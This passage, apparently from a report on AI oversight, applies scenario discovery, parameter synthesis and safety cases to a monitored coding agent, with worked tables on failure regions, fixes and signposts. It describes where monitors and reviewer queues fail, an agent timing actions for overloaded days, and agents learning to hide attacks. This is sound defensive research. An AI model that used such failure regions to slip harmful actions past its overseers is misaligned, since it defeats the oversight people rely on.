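| Region | Share caught | Result | Additional grid cases covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags within capacity, lead at least 400, accuracy at least 0.80 | At least 0.727 | Proved safe | 156 |
| Flags within capacity, lead at least 200, accuracy at least 0.95 | At least 0.722 | Proved safe | 26 |
| False flags at least 1.43 times capacity | Below 0.70 | Proved unsafe | 48 |
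| Lead at most 200, accuracy at most 0.90 | At most 0.684 | Proved unsafe | 26 |

The two unsafe regions contain the same 74 failures that PRIM found. But PRIM's rule "ratio above 1" also covers some schemes that would work, whereas the proved boundary of 1.43 excludes all such schemes.

These results hold for the formula, but the deployed scheme may not follow it. If only 90 percent of actions reach the monitor, the guaranteed share falls from 72.7 to 65.5 percent, below the threshold. The analyst can add the monitored share to the formula and prove that the region stays safe as long as at least 96.25 percent of actions reach the monitor. The company then has to measure that share too, and the proof still doesn't cover anything else the formula omits.

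The corner argument also depends on the shape of the model. In the middle-range model of debate, oversight works best at a moderate capability gap. A scheme could therefore fail at both ends of a range but pass in the middle, and checking only the ends would lead to the wrong conclusion that it fails throughout.

### Parameter synthesis

The four regions leave gaps between the tested levels. For instance, none of them includes a lead of 300 with an accuracy of 0.85. Parameter synthesis can fill such gaps automatically. It divides the possible values of a model's inputs into regions proved safe, regions proved unsafe and regions still undecided, which makes it the formal method most similar to scenario discovery.

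Researchers developed it for Markov chains, models that move between a set of states with certain probabilities. In a parametric Markov chain, some of these probabilities are unknown and appear as letters. One such chain, from Jansen, Junges and Katoen (2022), in *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models*, could describe a flag waiting for review. An engineer opens it with probability x; otherwise it expires unread. After opening it, the engineer returns it to the queue with probability y, perhaps to wait for more information, and otherwise makes a decision. Let p be the chance that a waiting flag eventually gets a decision, and q the same chance once an engineer has opened it. Then

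p = x × q

q = y × p + (1 − y)

and solving the two equations gives

p = x × (1 − y) / (1 − x × y)

If x is 0.9 and y is 0.5, 82 percent of flags get a decision. This share rises with x and falls with y, so it is at least 82 percent whenever x is 0.9 or higher and y is 0.5 or lower.

Real models can have millions of states, so the work requires software. Storm and PRISM are model checkers, programs that calculate such probabilities for given inputs. PROPhESY, a tool for parameter synthesis, searches the whole range of inputs:

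1. Sample some points and use a model checker to label each one safe or unsafe.
2. Propose a rectangle in which all the sampled points have the same label.
3. Try to prove that every point in the rectangle has that label.
4. If the attempt fails, add any counterexample to the samples and try smaller rectangles.
5. Stop when the proved rectangles cover a chosen share of the space, such as 95 percent.

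Scenario discovery has equivalents of the first two steps of parameter synthesis, but not of the proof. PRIM also proposes a box from labelled samples, although the box may contain some cases with the wrong label.

The gap in the worked example shows how the splitting works. Consider leads from 200 to 400 and accuracies from 0.80 to 0.95, with every flag read. If the worst corner of a rectangle passes, the whole rectangle is safe. If the best corner fails, the whole rectangle is unsafe. Otherwise, the analyst cuts it into four equal pieces and checks each of those. The table counts all the pieces at their current size, including those inside rectangles already settled:

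| Pieces | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 16 | 9 | 1 | 6 |
| 64 | 42 | 10 | 12 |

After three rounds of cutting, 81 percent of the area is settled. The undecided pieces lie along the boundary between success and failure, and no finite number of rectangles can match a curved boundary exactly. *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (Junges, Ábrahám and colleagues, 2019) therefore covers only most of the space. In its example, two biased coins simulate a die, and the goal is to find which biases give a "two" at least 15 percent of the time. Rectangles cover 95 percent of the possible biases.

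### Limits on the number of parameters

Halving the range of every condition produces 4 regions with two conditions, 256 with the coding agent's eight, and 32,768 with fifteen. How soon this growth becomes a problem depends on how the software verifies each region.

An exact method gives the equations to a solver, which searches the region for any point that violates the property. According to Jansen and colleagues, this doesn't scale beyond a few parameters. A faster method, parameter lifting, drops the requirement that a parameter have the same value everywhere in the model. At each state, it assigns the parameter whichever end of its range is worse. If the property holds even then, it holds for every combination in which each parameter has a single value. In one of their examples, the probability of reaching a certain state must not exceed 48/60. Parameter lifting gives an upper limit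 of 47/60, so the property holds throughout the region.

Parameter lifting also covers impossible combinations, such as reviewer accuracy being high and low at the same moment, so it may fail to prove that a safe region is safe. Splitting a region into smaller ones reduces this error but leaves more regions to check. Jansen and colleagues find that the method works very well with up to about 15 parameters, or with more if the repeated use of a parameter has little effect.

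Neither parameter lifting nor the exact method is always faster. On a one-parameter model of a computer network, parameter lifting covered 64 percent of the range within milliseconds but only 2 percent more in the next hour, while the exact method covered at least 99 percent within 15 seconds. On three models with eight parameters each, the software covered 80 to 90 percent of the space in roughly 100 to 1,000 seconds, so eight conditions are manageable for some models. The number of states is less of an obstacle, since *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2016), an earlier paper with the same main title, reports results for models with millions of states.

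Parameter synthesis has a clear advantage for control protocols, because an analyst could use it to prove that a scheme holds whatever the agent decides. Parameter lifting also works on Markov decision processes, which extend Markov chains by including choices, so the analyst could treat the agent's decision to wait for an overloaded day as one of those choices. Scenario discovery needs worst-case scoring to account for such choices. However, parameter synthesis would require the analyst to reduce the agent, monitor and engineers to states and probabilities. Its published uses include circuits, network protocols and satellite collision avoidance, so applying it to AI oversight would be an adaptation.

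A practical compromise is to run PRIM on a detailed simulation, then build a simplified model of the two or three conditions that matter and try to prove the boundaries of the failure regions in that model. If the proved regions contradict the simulation, the simplified model has left out something important.

### The three approaches compared

Other industries use both proof and sampling. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with estimates of the remaining risk. They argue for the same combination in AI, although the opacity of current models makes firm guarantees difficult.

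The NASA presentation *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) describes sampling as a one-sided proof, because it can show that a system fails but not that it never will. The table applies this distinction to oversight schemes.

| | Red-teaming | Scenario discovery | Formal verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | The real scheme, a safe place to attack it and skilled or automated attackers | A model that can run many times, ranges for the conditions and a failure threshold | A mathematical model, a precisely stated property and a proof checker |
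| What it returns | Specific attacks that worked | Simple rules for where failures cluster, with coverage and density | A proof for every case in a region, or sometimes a counterexample |
| What it means to find no failures | These attackers found nothing in the time they had | The sampled ranges probably contain no large failure region, but could contain a small one | With a completed proof, the model has no failures in that region; without one, the question is still open |
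| Cost | Testers' time, spent again on each new system | Building the model; runs are cheap for a formula and expensive for live tests | Writing the model and specification; AI is making the proofs themselves much cheaper |
| Main way of misleading | People take a clean result as evidence of safety against attacks nobody tried | People trust rules from a wrong model, or read shares of cases as probabilities | People take a true theorem about the model as a guarantee about the deployed scheme |

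## Using the failure regions to revise a scheme and decide on deployment

A company can use a failure region to decide what to change in its oversight scheme. In Robust Decision Making, analysts propose a change aimed at the region, rerun the same cases with the change in place, and search the remaining failures for a new region. Reusing the cases ensures that any improvement comes from the change rather than from an easier sample. The analysts repeat this process until people can accept the remaining failures. If no affordable change makes those failures acceptable, the company has to limit the deployment or cancel it.

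### Two fixes for the example scheme

The 256-case example has two failure regions, an overloaded queue and a weak pairing of monitor and reviewers. The company could double review capacity, which would raise its four levels to 2, 4, 8 and 16 percent of all actions. It could also require reviewers to recognise at least 95 percent of the harmful actions they read, which removes the two lowest accuracy levels and leaves 128 cases.

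| Scheme | Failures | Share | What still fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74 of 256 | 28.9% | Overloaded queues and weak pairings |
| Double capacity | 46 of 256 | 18.0% | Weak pairings, and the queue when false flags are 4% and capacity is 2% |
| Accuracy at least 0.95 | 24 of 128 | 18.8% | Overloaded queues only |
| Both | 8 of 128 | 6.3% | The queue when false flags are 4% and capacity is 2% |

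The two single fixes have almost the same failure rate but leave different failure regions. Doubling review capacity doesn't help when a weak monitor sends its flags to careless reviewers. Better reviewers still miss problems in flagged cases they don't have time to read.

The accuracy requirement counts as a fix only if the company can enforce it. An engineer would have to recognise 59 planted harmful actions in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that their accuracy is above 0.95. Even then, a scheme with a monitor lead of only 200 points would pass with almost no margin.

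Rerunning the cases can also expose side effects. Suppose engineers reach the required accuracy by reading half as fast, which halves review capacity. Failures then rise to 48 of 128 cases (37.5 percent), more than under the original scheme. Doubling the staff would only restore the old capacity and bring the failure rate back to 18.8 percent.

### Choosing between the fixes

The choice depends partly on how likely people think each failure region is. The two managers discussed earlier agree on a 10 percent chance of a weak pairing, but one puts the chance of overload at 5 percent and the other at 40 percent. Doubling capacity fixes two of the three overloaded combinations of false flags and capacity. If those three are equally likely, doubling capacity cuts each manager's chance of overload by two-thirds.

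| Scheme | Chance of failure, first manager | Chance of failure, second manager |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.5% | 46% |
| Double capacity | 11.5% | 22% |
| Accuracy at least 0.95 | 5% | 40% |
| Both | 1.7% | 13.3% |

The first manager should prefer better reviewers and the second should prefer more capacity. The preference switches when the chance of overload is about 14 percent, so the managers only have to agree on whether the chance is above or below that.

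*Modeling Uncertainty in IAV* (Lempert, 2016) describes a map of this kind that RAND produced for the Colorado River. Analysts tested the river's management plan in 24,000 futures and found that the average flow over fifty years and the flow in the driest eight-year period mattered most. They grouped the futures into four scenarios, then mapped which strategy was best under different beliefs about the scenarios' probabilities. Current management was best under only one set of beliefs. In the most severe scenario, even the improved strategies failed, and the region might need far larger changes. An AI company could likewise find a failure region that no revision of its oversight scheme removes, and it should decide before deployment what it will do if it ends up there.

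Cost matters too, but the analyst doesn't always need precise prices. RAND had no good cost data when it compared revisions of the Southern California water plan, so it ranked them by how hard they would be to carry out. Lempert and colleagues report that adopting every early investment considered would have removed almost all the failures. The agency settled for an easier package that removed most of them.

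### Signposts and agreed responses

A company doesn't have to make every fix at the start. It can set up signposts, which are measured quantities that show when a deployment is nearing a failure region, and decide in advance how to respond. The water plan's signpost was the gap between projected supply and demand. Under the adaptive plans, the agency would check the gap every five years and act if it passed a preset threshold. Adding this rule to the original plan, with no new early investments, cut the failing cases from nearly 120 to about 30.

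The company could agree to slow the coding agent whenever the monitor raises more flags than engineers can read. If flags arrive twice as fast as engineers can read them, the agent does half as much work until the engineers catch up. With this rule in the model, the queue never overloads, and only the 32 cases with a weak pairing (12.5 percent) fail. Both managers would then put the chance of failure at 10 percent, because failure no longer depends on the quantity they disagree about.

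Assuming again that the three overloaded combinations are equally likely, the rule makes the agent lose an average of 58 percent of its work during overload. The first manager would expect to lose about 3 percent of the agent's total work, and the second about 23 percent. If the second manager is right, also doubling review capacity would reduce the loss to about 7 percent.

These are possible signposts for the scheme, with illustrative warning levels:

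| Signpost | Warning level | Response agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Daily flags divided by the number engineers can read | 0.8 | Call in standby reviewers; at 1.0, software slows the agent |
| Planted attacks that the monitor catches, out of 100 | Fewer than 85 | Remove the agent's access to customer data until a monitor passes |
| Planted harmful flags that engineers recognise, out of 100 | Fewer than 95 | Have a second engineer read every flag |

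The first response is partly automatic because a software update could double the flags overnight, leaving no time for a meeting. The OpenAI agent described earlier kept running for more than two hours after a person began reviewing it.

A signpost also needs enough data. A monitor with a true detection rate of 90 percent would catch fewer than 85 of 100 planted attacks about 4 percent of the time, causing a false alarm. A monitor whose rate had slipped to 76 percent would fail to trigger the warning about 2 percent of the time. If the company planted only 20 attacks and set the warning to trigger when fewer than 17 were caught, false alarms would rise to 13 percent and missed warnings to 26 percent. Mengesha points out that false alarms create pressure to relax the standard, while missed warnings let harm build up.

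The test has to stay comparable over time and still reflect what the current agent can do. If the company replays the same recorded attacks every month, the monitor's score will stay steady even after a new version of the agent becomes better at hiding. It makes more sense to keep the tasks and scoring fixed and have the current agent generate new attacks.

### Sharing response plans between organisations

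Some responses depend on other organisations. If the coding company's monitor comes from an outside supplier and the supplier discovers a weakness in it, all the supplier's customers may have lower detection rates than they think, and they can respond only if the supplier tells them.

Mengesha's proposed Scenario Response Registry would make such plans visible before a crisis. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios chosen by an independent panel with rotating members. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file "if-then" plans stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans, point out gaps and overlaps, and suggest improvements. A company with a good plan could get lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government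 contracts. A company might also post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act when its trigger was met.

Failure regions could give scenarios measurable triggers. A trigger such as "the monitor catches fewer than 85 of 100 planted attacks" is easier to plan for than "the monitor becomes unreliable", because the supplier knows when to warn its customers and the customers know when to restrict their agents. The scenario library could be public while access to individual plans stayed restricted, as Mengesha suggests. Restricting the plans for a control protocol would also make it harder for an AI system to learn which behaviour triggers a response.

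The registry is still a proposal, and Mengesha lists several ways it could go wrong. Organisations might file plans that they can't or won't carry out, or treat a filed plan as sufficient preparation. Companies might lobby to keep awkward scenarios out of the library. Regular exercises would expose some empty plans. Mengesha's smallest useful version of the registry includes these exercises, a set of scenarios, willing participants and a body to review the plans. It could start in one country or among a few companies.

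### Failure regions in a safety case

Before deploying the agent, the company may have to justify its decision in a safety case. Touzet and colleagues describe the usual structure: the author divides a claim about safety into smaller claims, supports each with evidence, and looks for "defeaters", conditions under which the argument would fail. A failure region can serve as a defeater with measured boundaries. For the revised coding scheme, the argument might look like this:

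| Claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The scheme works outside the known failure regions | Results on new cases, or a proof | Failures that no region covers |
| The deployment is outside those regions | Logs of flags and reading time; planted attacks | Tests that are easier than real attacks |
| The company will notice and respond if conditions change | Signpost records and drills | A response that comes too late |
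| The model includes the conditions that matter | Red-team attacks outside the regions | An attack that succeeds for an unmodelled reason |

All four claims have to hold. If a reviewer is 95 percent confident in each and treats them as independent, their confidence in the whole argument is only about 81 percent.

Touzet and colleagues warn against using a safety case as a substitute for risk modelling. An author trying to prove that a system is safe looks for the minimum evidence needed, and may never examine the other ways the system could fail. They cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias and would work better if their authors tried to show that the system was unsafe. Scenario discovery partly does this, because it starts from failures. However, it identifies only the conditions for failure. An analyst would still have to trace the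 full chain of events from a mistake to a harm and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be, all of which Touzet and colleagues include in risk modelling.

A regulator could use a failure region without knowing its probability. Aircraft makers must show that a plane can still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely that happens. A regulator could similarly require an oversight scheme to keep catching 70 percent of harmful actions when flags reach twice the engineers' capacity. The original scheme would fail this test even with the best monitor and reviewers, but adding the rule that slows the agent would let it pass unless the pairing was weak.

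The decision to deploy then depends on where the company's operating conditions fall relative to the failure regions. If the logs and tests show that they are well outside every region, the company can deploy with signposts in place. If they are near a boundary, it can limit the agent's access or workload to create a margin. If the company can't tell which side of a boundary it is on, it should treat the scheme as failing, because otherwise it would benefit from not measuring these conditions.

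### Whether the results help people decide

Experiments on decision-makers offer some support for scenarios, but none involved AI oversight. Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, asked participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several goals and an uncertain future. One group used a decision tool that presented scenarios, and the other a version that presented forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group chose robust strategies significantly more often, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst futures.

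*Scenarios Emergent!* (Lempert, 2017) reports that only 25 percent of the options were close to the best available trade-offs between the goals, and only 5 percent held up in the worst cases. A strategy chosen at random would therefore rarely have been robust.

However, the experiment's measure of success favours caution. A robust strategy usually gives up some performance in the most likely future, so if the forecasts were accurate, the forecast group may have chosen well. Gong and colleagues also tested how people choose between strategies more than whether they can invent new ones. The original project description, the Center for Research on Environmental Decisions' *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, proposed measuring whether people would discover a successful adaptive strategy that was missing from their initial options. Discovering a new strategy is closer to what a company does when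 it revises an oversight scheme.

Parker and colleagues (see the worked example) studied scenario discovery itself. They reported which scenarios people preferred and found useful, but not whether anyone made a better decision. Lempert, who helped develop the method, co-wrote both studies, so an independent test would be valuable.

Scenarios can also make decisions worse. In an experiment on forecasting product demand, participants who saw best-case and worst-case scenarios as well as past sales made less accurate forecasts and worse production decisions. They seemed to focus on whichever scenario matched the latest sales figure and dismiss the other. A manager who has just had a quiet week might dismiss a warning about overload in the same way.

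A company could test this cheaply on its own managers. It could give half of them the failure regions and half a single forecast, ask them all to choose among several revisions of the scheme, and score their choices on unseen cases.

### Misuse and outside review

The easiest way to misuse scenario discovery is to narrow the input ranges until no failures remain. In the example, assuming that reviewers are at least 95 percent accurate gives the same result as requiring that accuracy: 24 failures in 128 cases. If the company also assumes that false flags never exceed 1 percent, 64 cases remain and none fail. Both assumptions sound reasonable, and the company could truthfully report "no failures in any tested case" without mentioning either one. The official estimates for terrorism insurance depended on a similar choice about a single input.

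A company can also fool itself by revising the scheme until it passes one set of cases. It should test the final version on new cases, wider ranges of the uncertain inputs, and any conditions the fix introduced, such as the chance that the software fails to slow the agent. RAND did a similar check in its early study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies. It had based its recommendation on six of the model's 30 uncertain inputs. It then used a search algorithm to vary the others, looking for futures that would contradict the recommendation, and found no plausible ones.

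An outside reviewer should ask for enough material to repeat the analysis and change it:

| What to ask for | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Dated records of the ranges and failure threshold, with reasons for every change | Whether the company moved them after seeing the results |
| The model and the raw result of every case | Whether the conclusion survives a different threshold or wider ranges |
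| Conditions that the analyst considered but left out | Failures that the search had no chance of finding |
| Failures outside every region, and the results of the statistical checks | Whether the simple rules hide exceptions or chance patterns |
| Recent measurements from the deployed scheme | Whether the company is really outside the regions |
| Signpost records, including warnings that led to no action | Whether people carry out the agreed responses |

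The reviewer should then choose their own ranges and run the model again. Access to private evidence can change the verdict, as it did when METR reviewed Anthropic's monitoring.

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, sets a stricter standard. Touzet and colleagues explain that it certifies a submarine only on facts that people can verify by observation, measurement or testing, and that it keeps design, materials and testing separate so that each can check the others. Under that standard, a simulated failure rate of 6.3 percent would not count as evidence for deployment, but records of planted attacks and timed drills could, particularly if the people who ran them did not build the scheme.
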